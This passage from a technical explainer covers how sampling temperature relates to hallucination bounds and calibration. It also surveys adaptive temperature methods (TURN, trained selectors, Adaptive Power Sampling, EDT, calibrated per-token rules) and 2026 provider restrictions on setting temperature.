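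The theorem applies to any distribution over texts, so it holds at every temperature, but moving T away from 1 usually increases the miscalibration term, which weakens the bound. Suppose a model chooses each claim in a single step, with 80% of its probability divided equally among 1,000 facts it has seen and 20% divided equally among a million unseen claims, nearly all false. At T = 1 the model is calibrated, and almost 20% of its output is false. At T = 0.5 only about 0.006% is false, because each unseen claim was already thousands of times less likely than each seen fact. Miscalibration rises to about 20 percentage points, so the bound falls to zero.

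Simulations support this trade-off. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucinations. This changed the training rather than the temperature, but it relied on the same term in the bound.

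### What changes when a user asks a question

In the example with 1,000 known facts, a lower temperature reduces errors because the model can choose a subject it knows. When a user asks for a particular person's birthday, the model can't choose the subject, so temperature can only shift probability among the 365 dates and "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues extend the theory to such questions. In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and there is only one way to write it. The training data are free of errors but may contain "I don't know". With probability at least 99%,

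error rate ≥ share of questions seen once − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ is a simple measure of miscalibration. To calculate δ, take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, and compare their total share of the model's output with their share of the training distribution. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

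This bound also holds at any temperature if δ is recalculated for the new distribution. For a greedy decoder that never abstains, on data that always supply an answer, δ equals the error rate, so the lower bound on errors is only about half what it was before. A direct argument gives a stronger bound. If the training data contain nothing about a person's birthday, any date the model names has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, whether it names the same date on every run or a different one. Under these assumptions, the only way to avoid the error is to abstain, and lowering T achieves that only if "I don't know" is more likely than any single date.

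The arbitrary-facts bound is a special case of a broader result that links writing to checking. Suppose someone uses the model's own probabilities to sort valid answers from errors, accepting those above 1/m, and tests this on an equal mix of the two. If V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − V/m − δ

This result requires error-free training data but holds for any model, so it still holds after the temperature changes, provided the sorting errors and δ are both measured again at the new temperature. The paper gives a separate argument for why δ should be small. If multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor improved the model's predictions, training would already have made that change. This argument covers only the distribution that training produced, at T = 1. It doesn't cover models trained further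 by reinforcement learning, as most chat models are. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

For this reason Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of answers, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly.

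One of their theorems has no calibration term. It covers questions with exactly one valid answer and no option to abstain:

error rate ≥ 2 (1 − 1/C) × opt

C is the smallest number of choices, and opt is the lowest rate of sorting errors that any model of the given type can achieve. The bound still holds after a change of temperature if the changed model still belongs to that type. The paper's example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The model uses only the words "out of", so it gives the same probabilities for both sentences. If it picks "her mind" with probability x, it is wrong on the second sentence with probability x and on the first with probability 1 − x, so its average error rate is one half at every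 temperature. Greedy decoding always gets one sentence right and the other wrong.

Modern models have similar blind spots. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. Spelling out the word changed the text the answer depended on, and so changed the logits.

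### Hallucination against breadth

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies a different trade-off, between avoiding hallucination and producing the full range of valid strings. It treats a language as an infinite set of valid strings and any string outside that set as a hallucination. A generator sees random examples from one language in a known list of candidates. The paper proves that no generator in a broad class, which includes those that write one token at a time, can eventually produce every unseen valid string and nothing else, however many examples it sees. The result requires the list to be "non-identifiable", meaning that no procedure could always work out the true language from examples alone. Most lists of interest are non-identifiable.

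The theorem concerns which strings have a nonzero probability of appearing, not how often they appear. Any temperature above zero leaves that set unchanged, so the theorem applies equally at T = 0.1 and T = 1. It counts a model as failing whether one string in a trillion is false or one in two, so it cannot show whether a lower T makes hallucination rarer. Greedy decoding and truncation do shrink the set. They escape the impossibility result by giving up breadth, but nothing guarantees that the strings they keep are valid. Generators can provably achieve both breadth and validity, for any countable list, if they see examples of invalid strings as well as valid ones. Feedback after the main training could provide the invalid examples.

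### Wrong answers given with high certainty

Models make some settled errors on questions they can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model could answer but got wrong with high certainty when the prompt changed slightly. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer under greedy decoding and in all of five samples at T = 0.5. They then put a new introduction before the same question. One introduction read like a child asking for help with a school project, and another described two students taking a test and contained spelling mistakes. They kept the cases where the greedy answer was now wrong.

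They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and the entropy of sampled answers grouped by meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In the set-ups they illustrate, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty above this threshold. For Mistral-7B in the child setting, about a fifth of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 50%, and for the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth had a probability of at least 90%.

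Changing the temperature can do little to correct a wrong answer that has a probability of 90%. If a single right answer has the other 10%, halving the temperature raises the wrong answer's probability to 99%, and even doubling it only lowers that probability to 75%. A small change in the wording of the prompt changed whether the answer was right, because it changed the logits themselves.

The high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would explain. With the instruction-tuned Mistral on trivia questions, 36% of the high-certainty errors that occurred under either of the two introductions occurred under both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors. Methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain miss many of these high-certainty errors. The study covers only small models, and it counts a model as "knowing" an answer if it answered correctly under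 one form of prompt.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested for knowledge that never appears in a model's output. They asked three small models roughly 1,700 questions with hard-to-guess answers, such as the name of someone's spouse, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question at T = 1. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. A correct answer that does not appear in 1,000 samples very probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one sample, so a user who asks a few times is very unlikely to see it.

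The researchers also trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the model's internal calculations instead of its token probabilities. On 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers gave a 12% relative improvement in accuracy over greedy decoding. They estimate that a further 40% improvement would be possible if the models generated the right answers that the classifier already ranks first.

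## How can a system choose a temperature for each question?

No single temperature suits every question, so an adaptive system needs some information about the question before it chooses a temperature. That information can be as crude as the type of task or as detailed as a dozen draft answers. More specific information usually takes more computation to collect.

### Rules by type of task

Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) noted in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* that commercial providers' guides recommended a low temperature for analytical tasks and one close to 1 for creative tasks. A developer can turn that advice into a lookup table that matches each type of task to a temperature, which takes almost no computation. However, the table gives easy and hard arithmetic questions the same temperature because they are the same type of task.

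*FAB-Bench* (Qian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a far more detailed rule, but uses it to write test questions rather than to answer them. The questions test systems that search a company's documents before answering. A language model writes each question from an excerpt about chip manufacturing, and the rule sets a lower temperature when the excerpt is full of exact technical terms.

It sorts each excerpt into one of three precision levels by counting terms from a list of 431. An excerpt is high-precision if technical terms, weighted by category, make up more than 20% of its words, or if it mentions enough different terms from the two most exacting categories. Five different performance parameters, such as threshold voltage and leakage current, are enough. The temperature range is 0.4 to 0.8 for high precision, 0.5 to 0.9 for medium and 0.6 to 1.0 for low. The full formula is

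T = T_min + (T_max − T_min) × min(k/20, 0.8) + c + min(0.25, 0.08a) + min(0.15, 0.05s)

Here k is the number of questions written so far, and c is an adjustment for the main subject, from −0.10 for performance parameters to +0.05 for applications. The variable a is the number of failed attempts, and s is the number of consecutive drafts the system has rejected as too similar to earlier questions. The system then keeps T between 0.1 and 1.0.

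For a high-precision excerpt about performance parameters, the first question gets T = 0.4 − 0.10 = 0.30. After ten questions and one draft rejected for similarity, T is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.63. Raising T after a rejection makes sense because at a low temperature the model would probably write much the same question again. The rule also lowers top-p as T rises, from 0.95 to 0.90 when T exceeds 0.4 and to 0.85 when T exceeds 0.7, which removes some of the unlikely tokens that the higher temperature would let in.

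Experts rated 18 questions from each version of the system on a scale from 1 to 5. When the rule replaced a fixed T of 0.5 and nothing else changed, average accuracy rose from 4.67 to 4.89 but diversity fell from 3.67 to 3.39, although Qian and colleagues designed the rule partly to increase diversity. When the threshold for rejecting similar questions was also adaptive, accuracy dropped to 4.33. The complete system scored 5.00 for accuracy and 4.53 for diversity, but it also had rewritten prompts. No version combined those prompts with a fixed temperature, so we can't tell from the ratings whether adapting T helped the complete system.

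### Measuring where a model's answers break down

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, choose a temperature by measuring how a model's output changes as the temperature rises, whereas hand-picked temperatures are set without regard to the model. Their method, TURN, is for systems that sample many answers to a question and combine them, either by majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, or by best-of-N, which scores every answer and returns the highest-scoring one. Both need variety, because extra copies of the same answer don't help. But if the temperature is too high, most of the answers are nonsense. TURN is designed to find the temperature at which the output starts to break down in this way.

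The procedure needs questions from the task but not their correct answers. It picks a question at random and has the model answer it once at each candidate temperature, in steps of 0.1. For each answer, it records the average entropy of the token distributions. It repeats this with more questions, averages the entropies at each temperature and takes the logarithm of each average. It then chooses the first temperature at which the curve of log-entropy bends upward (its second derivative becomes positive). For best-of-N, it adds 0.1 to that temperature, because one good answer is enough.

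Suppose the average entropy is 0.20, 0.24, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.38 at temperatures of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Entropy then rises by 20%, 13%, 7% and 31% from one temperature to the next. The percentage increase shrinks until 0.8 and then jumps, so TURN picks 0.8.

Du and colleagues found that entropy jumped at higher temperatures only when a model had to continue from tokens it had sampled itself. When they made the model follow the text of its greedy answer, entropy stayed low. A higher temperature flattens every token distribution in both cases, so flattening alone does not explain the jump. They suggest that one improper token makes another more likely. In their simulation, each step has a probability p of producing an improper token. An improper token raises that probability to 1 − (1 − p)^m for the next step, where m is greater than 1, and a proper token lowers it to p^m, though never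 below its starting value. With m = 2 and p = 10%, one improper token raises the probability to 19% and a second raises it to 34%. The simulated entropy stays fairly flat at first and then climbs steeply, as it does in real models.

Du and colleagues tested 13 small open models on competition maths with majority voting and 13 on programming with best-of-N. For programming they counted a problem as solved if any sample passed its tests, which is pass@K. With 128 samples per question, TURN's choice came within two percentage points of the best temperature's accuracy for nearly all the models. These are the average losses in accuracy compared with the best temperature for each model:

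| Setting | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.1 | 8.6 points | 22.5 points |
| T = 0.7 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |
| T = 0.9 | 3.1 points | 0.9 points |
| TURN | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |

TURN beat the best fixed setting for each task by half a point or less. Avoiding a very low temperature mattered much more, at least when the system combined 128 samples. With only a few samples, lower temperatures tended to do better.

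TURN picks one temperature for a given model and task and uses it for every question in that task. Forty rounds were enough for a good estimate with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the candidate temperatures run from 0 to 1.5, forty rounds take 640 answers, which adds little computation per question when the task has thousands of questions. Running the same procedure separately for each question would take five times as many answers as the 128-sample vote.

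### Training a selector on preferences

Dhuliawala and colleagues trained a small network to choose the temperature from the question. They attached it to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and left the model's weights unchanged. In the whole-answer variant, the network runs once, after the model has processed the prompt. It takes the model's internal numbers at the prompt's last token and gives a probability to each of six temperatures: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The system uses the most probable temperature for the entire answer. Another variant chooses a temperature at every token.

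Nobody has a list of the right temperature for each question, so the network learns from comparisons between answers. For each training prompt, the system samples several answers, each at a temperature drawn from the network's current probabilities. It then scores the answers, by correctness for maths and with a reward model for other prompts. (A reward model is a separate model trained to rate answers.) The best and worst answers form a preference pair. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

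loss = −log [P(T_c)^β / (P(T_c)^β + P(T_r)^β)]

where T_c is the temperature behind the better answer, T_r is the temperature behind the worse one, and β is a constant. The loss falls as probability moves from T_r to T_c. If both answers came from the same temperature, the fraction is one half whatever the network does, so the pair has no effect.

Training a selector on the worst answers as well as the best helps it avoid temperatures that produce many of both. Suppose T = 1 produces 50 of the best answers but 70 of the worst, while T = 0 produces 30 of the best and 10 of the worst. A selector trained only on the best answers would favour T = 1, although T = 0 has a better ratio of best to worst answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a selector trained only on the best answers got 78.9% right, compared with 81.6% for one trained on pairs of best and worst answers.

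Always using greedy decoding also gave 81.6%. The selector had learned to choose low temperatures for maths problems, so it only matched greedy decoding. Its advantage came from handling mixed requests. The researchers trained one selector on 4,000 prompts, of which half were general instructions, a quarter were maths problems and a quarter were requests for short stories. This selector chose low temperatures for maths, high ones for stories and mostly middling ones for general instructions. For example, it chose T = 0 for a prompt asking for the capital of Guinea-Bissau and T = 1 for one asking for a story about a bitter rivalry.

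Averaged over the three kinds of prompt, the selector's answers beat those at every fixed temperature in head-to-head comparisons. On general instructions the lead was small: the selector won 50.8% of comparisons against T = 0.4 and 54.9% against T = 1 (50% would be a tie). The same reward model chose the training pairs and judged the test answers for stories and general instructions, so these wins show that the selector learned to choose temperatures whose answers that reward model rates highly, but not that the answers were more accurate.

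Most of the work is in training, which requires several scored answers for each of the 4,000 prompts. After that, choosing a temperature takes one pass through a small network.

### Adaptive Power Sampling

A system can learn more about a question by trying to answer it several times. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attempts to adapt whole-answer sharpening to each question. Karan and Du used this technique with a fixed exponent of α = 4, where a higher α sharpens more. In a trial on 20 maths problems, accuracy on one problem was perfect at α = 2, while accuracy on another did not peak until α = 16.

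Xiao and colleagues first worked out when more sharpening helps. Let P be the probability that a sampled answer is right. Then

dP/dα = P (1 − P) × (average log-probability of right answers − average log-probability of wrong answers)

Both averages are over answers drawn at the current α, and the log-probabilities are the model's before sharpening. Raising α therefore helps when the model gives right answers higher probabilities, on average, than wrong ones. The effect can change sign as α grows, because the averages move toward the most probable right answer and the most probable wrong answer. In an earlier example, a wrong answer had a probability of 40%, the right one had 35%, and 25 other wrong answers had 1% each. At α = 1, the right answer is more probable than the average wrong one, so some sharpening helps. At high α, the 40% answer dominates the average for wrong answers, so further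 sharpening hurts.

The formula requires knowing which answers are right, and a system answering a new question doesn't know that. Adaptive Power Sampling (APS) uses agreement between answers as a substitute:

1. Draw four answers at α = 4, using Karan and Du's method of repeatedly rewriting parts of the text.
2. Calculate the log-probability of each complete answer, which Xiao and colleagues call its self-reward. Subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation to get a standardised score, z.
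3. Calculate each answer's agreement, v, which is the share of the other samples with the same final answer.
4. Multiply each answer's z by the difference between its v and the average v, then average the four products to get g.
5. Add 2g to α, keeping the result between 1 and 8.
6. Repeat with new answers at the new α. Stop when g is close to zero, α no longer changes, the sampler rejects nearly all its proposed rewrites, or the budget of 12 answers cannot cover another batch.
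7. Spend any remaining budget at the last α that passed the sampler check. Return the most common answer among the samples drawn at that α, and break ties by average self-reward.

Suppose three of the first four answers to a maths problem are 12 and the other is 15:

| Final answer | Log-probability | z | Agreement v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −20 | 1.07 | 2/3 |
| 12 | −22 | 0.53 | 2/3 |
| 12 | −24 | 0 | 2/3 |
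| 15 | −30 | −1.60 | 0 |

Average agreement is 1/2, so g is 0.27 and α rises from 4 to 4.53. The more popular answer is also the more probable one, so APS sharpens further. If the lone 15 had a log-probability of −20 and the three 12s had −22, −24 and −30, g would be −0.18 and α would fall to 3.64. With these settings, the budget covers three batches, so α can change at most twice before the vote.

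Xiao and colleagues tested the method on three small open models. MATH500 contains competition maths problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. These are the percentages solved:

| Model | Test | Token temperature of 0.25 | Fixed α = 4 | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
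| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 52.4 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 30.3 | 31.8 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 51.2 | 57.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 35.3 | 38.9 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 36.6 | 42.4 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | HumanEval | 42.7 | 47.0 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GPQA | 43.0 | 34.5 | 38.9 |

APS beat Karan and Du's method by 3 to 11 points in all nine cases, but it was not always the best method. An ordinary low temperature did better on GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, and newer samplers with a fixed α of 4 scored slightly higher than APS on all three tests with Qwen2.5-7B. APS also helped a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B already trained with reinforcement learning, raising its MATH500 score from 49.2% with ordinary sampling to 54.9%.

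Part of the gain may come from voting. APS returns the winner of a vote among up to 12 answers, while Karan and Du's method returns a single answer. Xiao and colleagues do not report results for a 12-answer vote at a fixed α of 4, which would separate the effect of voting from that of adapting α. On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, APS solved 58.5% of the tasks with a budget of four answers, which allows one batch at α = 4 and no adaptation, compared with 57.3% for a single answer. It solved 62.8% with twelve answers and 64.6% with sixteen, but the larger budgets added both votes and chances to adapt.

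Karan and Du estimated that their sampler generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so 12 of its answers require roughly as many tokens as 100 ordinary ones.

### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

APS relies on agreement being a sign of correctness. When the model makes a settled error, most of the samples can agree on the same wrong answer. If all four do, their agreement scores are equal, so APS has no basis for choosing which way to change α. It leaves α unchanged and draws more answers, which will probably be wrong in the same way. If each draw has a 90% chance of giving the wrong answer and otherwise gives the right one, the right answer wins an outright majority of 12 draws on about one question in 20,000.

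A split can be worse because it can move α in the wrong direction. Suppose the correct answer in the table of four samples is 15. Its log-probability is −30 and the wrong answers average −22, so by the formula, raising α reduces accuracy, but APS raises it to 4.53. Whenever three of four samples share a wrong answer and the fourth is right, g has the opposite sign to the estimate computed from the correct labels.

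Agreement can still be a useful guide. The most common answer is right on many questions, and the overall gains suggest that this happened often enough in the three tests for the method to help. Xiao and colleagues do not report separate results for questions where the samples agreed on a wrong answer, so the size of the harm is unknown.

None of the other methods checks the answer either. TURN measures entropy, which can be low when the model repeats the same error. The preference-trained selector was trained using correct answers to maths problems, but its only input for a new question is the prompt. To catch an error that the model keeps repeating, a system needs information from outside the model's samples, such as a program's test results or a trusted source.

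### Where developers can still set the temperature

In 2026 the main commercial providers stopped letting developers set the temperature on many of their models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the temperature and top-p settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use it, so developers have to leave the temperature out of every request to those two models. These rules date from October 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2.

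The guide also tells developers who turn reasoning on to remove the settings that return token log-probabilities. Without those numbers, they can't calculate the entropy that TURN needs or the self-reward that APS needs. They can still ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, but only at whatever temperature OpenAI uses.

Anthropic made a similar change in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, which returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value (*Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 also rejects non-default values of temperature and top-p, according to LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three settings. Google ignores the temperature setting from Gemini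 3.6 Flash onward and plans to return errors later.

OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error, so an adaptive method could appear to work there while having no effect. A developer can check by repeatedly asking a question with many possible answers, such as a request for a random town, at two very different temperatures. If the answers vary equally at both, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

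The clearest published comment on the change is Anthropic's point, reported in the Opus 4.7 guide, that T = 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. This doesn't explain why Anthropic also removed the other values. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a post on the Devtalk forum, a developer asks how to replace T = 0 in applications that relied on it for nearly deterministic output.

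Providers offer written instructions and a reasoning-effort setting as partial replacements for temperature. The Opus 4.7 guide recommends using instructions to control the style of the output. A developer can ask for a brief factual answer or for ten different story ideas. Some models follow such instructions more closely than others. Anthropic found that telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above, and advises lowering the effort setting instead.

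Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers. GPT-6.1 Sol has five levels, from low to max, and defaults to medium. Claude Fable 5.2 also has five and defaults to high. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers change the level during a conversation, though Anthropic's feature is still in beta. OpenAI suggests raising it for difficult work and lowering it for routine follow-ups. A system can therefore still adjust effort for each question. More reasoning can change which answer is most likely, but unlike temperature, effort does not directly control how much repeated answers vary.

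Developers who run open-weight models themselves, using weights that anyone can download, still have full control over temperature. They also have the other access these methods need. TURN needs token probabilities, the trained selector needs the model's internal numbers, and the sampler behind APS must be able to keep the first part of an answer and have the model rewrite the rest. The usual way to do this is to supply the beginning of the model's answer in the request, but Anthropic's interface also rejects such requests for Claude Fable 5.2. The tests of TURN, the trained selector and APS all used open models with no more than 9 billion weights, so they don't show how much the methods would improve today's largest models.

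## How can a system change the temperature within one answer?

A temperature chosen for a whole question applies to every token of the answer, even though some tokens leave much more room for choice than others. Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Opera House opened. The answer can begin with "The", "It", "Sydney's" or many other words, and most of them lead to a good sentence, but only 1973 is right for the year. A high temperature adds harmless variety to the opening but also makes a wrong year more likely. A low temperature makes the right year more likely if the model ranks 1973 first, but it also makes nearly every answer begin the same way. Per-token methods are meant to allow variety in the opening and keep the year accurate by adjusting the temperature at each token.

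To change the temperature within one answer, a system needs a sign of which kind of token comes next. The sign that takes the least computation is the model's uncertainty, meaning how widely it spreads probability over the candidate tokens. When uncertainty is high, some researchers raise the temperature because several continuations may be valid, while others lower it because the model is likely to make a mistake.

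Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, trace the disagreement to confusing two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task. When many openings are acceptable, even a perfect model would spread its probability over them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when a model has not learned the year well. The two can produce identical token probabilities.

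### Three early rules

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Hot or Cold?*, studied where computer code is hard to predict. They ran a small code model over human-written programs and recorded how little probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The hardest tokens tended to come at the start of a line, and above all at the start of an indented block, where the program may go on with a loop, a condition or something else. Their rule, AdapT, uses two temperatures:

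T = a for the first token of a block, and T = b for every other token, with a > b

Pass@15 is the chance that at least one of 15 programs passes its tests, so it favors varied programs. On HumanEval, adaptive temperature raised pass@15 for the 13-billion-weight model CodeGeeX to 40.9%, from 36.0% at the best of four fixed temperatures. For CodeGen-2B, it stayed at 43.9%. On MBPP, a set of 500 short programming problems, the three models tested gained 0.4 to 2.2 points.

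Chang, Reitter and colleagues (2023), in *KL-Divergence Guided Temperature Sampling*, were concerned with answers based on a supplied document. Their method calculates the next-token probabilities twice, once with the document in view and once without it, and measures how much the two sets differ (their KL divergence). It then sets

T = T₀ × (1/2)^(KL/σ)

where T₀ is the starting temperature and σ is a constant. Each additional σ of divergence halves T. If the document makes a large difference to the next token, as it might for a name or a date, the model samples cautiously. If the document makes no difference, T stays at T₀. This rule takes neither side in the dispute, since it responds to the document's influence instead of the model's uncertainty. In tests on conversational question answering and summarisation, it gave a better balance between variety and support from the source than top-k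 or top-p.

Zhang, Bao and Huang (2024), in *EDT*, wanted a rule that needed only one set of probabilities. Entropy-based dynamic temperature calculates the entropy H of the next-token distribution and sets

T = T₀ × 0.8^(θ/H)

where θ controls how strongly T responds to entropy. When H is close to 0, so is T. As H grows, T rises towards T₀ but never exceeds it. Their reasoning was that a confident model should stick to its choice, while a model that is unsure can explore other options without much loss of quality.

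EDT was tested on versions of LLaMA2-13B fine-tuned separately for news summaries, two question-answering datasets and English-to-Chinese translation. It beat the best fixed temperature on three of the four tasks on a combined score of quality and variety, and on all four when that score was rescaled. However, quality was measured by how many words and phrases the output shared with a reference text. In a published example, five EDT summaries of an article about Michel Temer, a former president of Brazil, scored 24.7 for overlap, against 15.0 for summaries at a fixed temperature. One of the five EDT summaries states that Temer had died, and another that he had just received a nine-year prison sentence. None of the five mentions his arrest, which is the subject of the reference summary.

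### The case for lowering the temperature

Li and colleagues tested whether exploring at uncertain steps helps. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, solve the school maths problems in GSM8K. The model used greedy decoding except when the top token's probability fell in a chosen range, where it sampled from its full distribution. They took a majority vote over many answers. Sampling only at the least confident steps didn't improve the majority vote and added few new answers. The largest gains came from sampling where the top token had a probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

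This may be partly because very uncertain steps are rare in this kind of text. The researchers found that 0% of tokens in worked GSM8K solutions, after rounding, fell in the lowest confidence range, compared with 6% in short stories. A rule that samples only at very uncertain steps can therefore do little good or harm on maths problems.

In the same study, answers with more low-confidence steps were wrong more often. Low confidence is therefore a warning sign, but sampling at those steps may not have caused the errors, because a hard problem can produce both low confidence and a wrong answer.

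Their evidence also includes a table they call a calibration grid. To build it, they had the model read worked answers and, at each step, recorded the top token's probability and the rank of the token that actually came next. When the top probability was above 0.8, the top-ranked token was correct 91% of the time and the second-ranked token 4% of the time. When the top probability was low, the token at any given rank was rarely correct.

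The grid can't settle the dispute, because a token counts as right only if it matches the reference text. If five openings are equally good and a well-calibrated model gives each 20%, each will match the reference about one time in five, so all five will look unreliable although none is a mistake. Li and colleagues found the same falling pattern in short stories, where many continuations are valid.

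They propose three rules, each of which decides which tokens the decoder may draw from:

- Greedy-Threshold takes the top token whenever its probability is below 0.3. Otherwise it samples from the whole vocabulary.
- Calibrated-TopK looks up the current confidence range in the grid, finds the lowest-ranked token that was right at least 5% of the time, and samples from that rank upwards.
- Calibrated-ε fits a formula to the grid that turns a token's probability p into an estimated chance of being right, 10^A × p^B. It keeps the tokens for which the estimate is at least 5%.

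If no token meets the calibrated cut-off, the decoder picks the most probable one. Under the third rule, for example, if the fit gave A = −0.2 and B = 1.2, the decoder would drop every token with a probability below about 12%.

These are the percentages of questions that Qwen2.5-0.5B, an even smaller model, got right by a majority vote over 32 answers. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and Big-Bench-Hard is a mixture of reasoning tasks.

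| Method | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Big-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no restriction | 38.6 | 17.3 | 16.2 |
| Greedy-Threshold | 40.6 | 18.2 | 19.4 |
| Min-p | 46.6 | 18.6 | 31.7 |
| EDT | 46.7 | 18.4 | 31.7 |
| Calibrated-TopK | 47.1 | 18.7 | 31.6 |
| Calibrated-ε | 47.1 | 18.6 | 32.0 |

The calibrated rules and EDT both did well, even though EDT gives its highest temperatures to the most uncertain tokens. Greedy-Threshold, the purest form of the opposite policy, did much worse than either. One likely reason is that EDT ran with T₀ = 0.7, which sharpened every distribution, while Greedy-Threshold left most steps at T = 1, with their unlikely tokens still available. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 at every step, with no other rule, raised the GSM8K score to 46.9%.

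The researchers tested the dispute more directly by adding Greedy-Threshold to EDT, which stopped the decoder from exploring at the steps where EDT would have explored most. GSM8K scores for the three small Qwen models in this test rose or fell by no more than 0.3 points. On these problems, then, the choice of policy for the most uncertain tokens made hardly any difference.

The benefit of Greedy-Threshold also shrank as models grew. With a 32-billion-weight Qwen model at T = 1, it changed GSM8K scores by between −0.2 and +0.3 points. It helped GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, more on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. The share of correct individual answers rose from 48.7% to 55.2% on the 2024 problems and from 56.1% to 59.9% on the 2025 problems. The rule made less difference after a vote over 32 answers, because the vote would have corrected most of the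 sampling errors that the rule removed. With voting, the 2024 score was 92.6% with or without the rule, and the 2025 score rose from 90.0% to 91.1%.

Variety mattered more on code. With 32 attempts per MBPP problem, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 65.0% of problems using min-p but only 57.8% using Calibrated-ε, about the same as with no restriction. Li and colleagues attribute this to a noisy calibration grid and to a metric that counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

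### One sentence under both policies

The sentence "The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973" illustrates how each policy affects a factual statement. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives five possible opening words probabilities of 28%, 24%, 20%, 16% and 12%. For the year, it gives the same five probabilities to 1973, 1972, 1974, 1975 and 1971, in that order. After "opened", it gives "in" 97% and "on" 3%. Each year counts as one token, EDT uses T₀ = 0.7 and θ = 1, and entropy is in natural units.

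| Next token | Entropy | EDT (raises T when uncertain) | Greedy-Threshold (lowers T when uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 1.57 | T = 0.61, top word 33% | Top word 100% |
| "in" or "on" | 0.13 | T = 0.13, "in" almost 100% | No change, "in" 97% |
| Year | 1.57 | T = 0.61, 1973 gets 33% | 1973 gets 100% |

EDT keeps the openings varied, but two answers in three give the wrong year. Greedy-Threshold always gives the right year, but every answer starts with the same word. It also leaves the 3% chance of "on", which is harmless here because the sentence can continue with the full date.

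If the model had ranked 1972 first and 1973 second, Greedy-Threshold would have produced the wrong year, 1972, every time. EDT would still have produced 1973 in 26% of answers.

Both rules treat the opening and the year identically because the probabilities are identical. Greedy-Threshold may often not affect real openings, though. In a maths answer that Li and colleagues use as an illustration, the top token at the start of a sentence typically had a probability of at least 30%, so the rule would not have changed how those tokens were sampled. When the probabilities do match, a method needs more information to tell an open choice from a gap in knowledge.

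### REAL sampling: comparing models of different sizes

*REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares models of different sizes trained on the same data to estimate how much of their uncertainty comes from ignorance. A large model is usually more certain than a small one about who wrote a film's screenplay, because it has learned more such facts. It isn't much more certain about how the next sentence will begin, because many openings would be reasonable. If entropy falls as models grow, some of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

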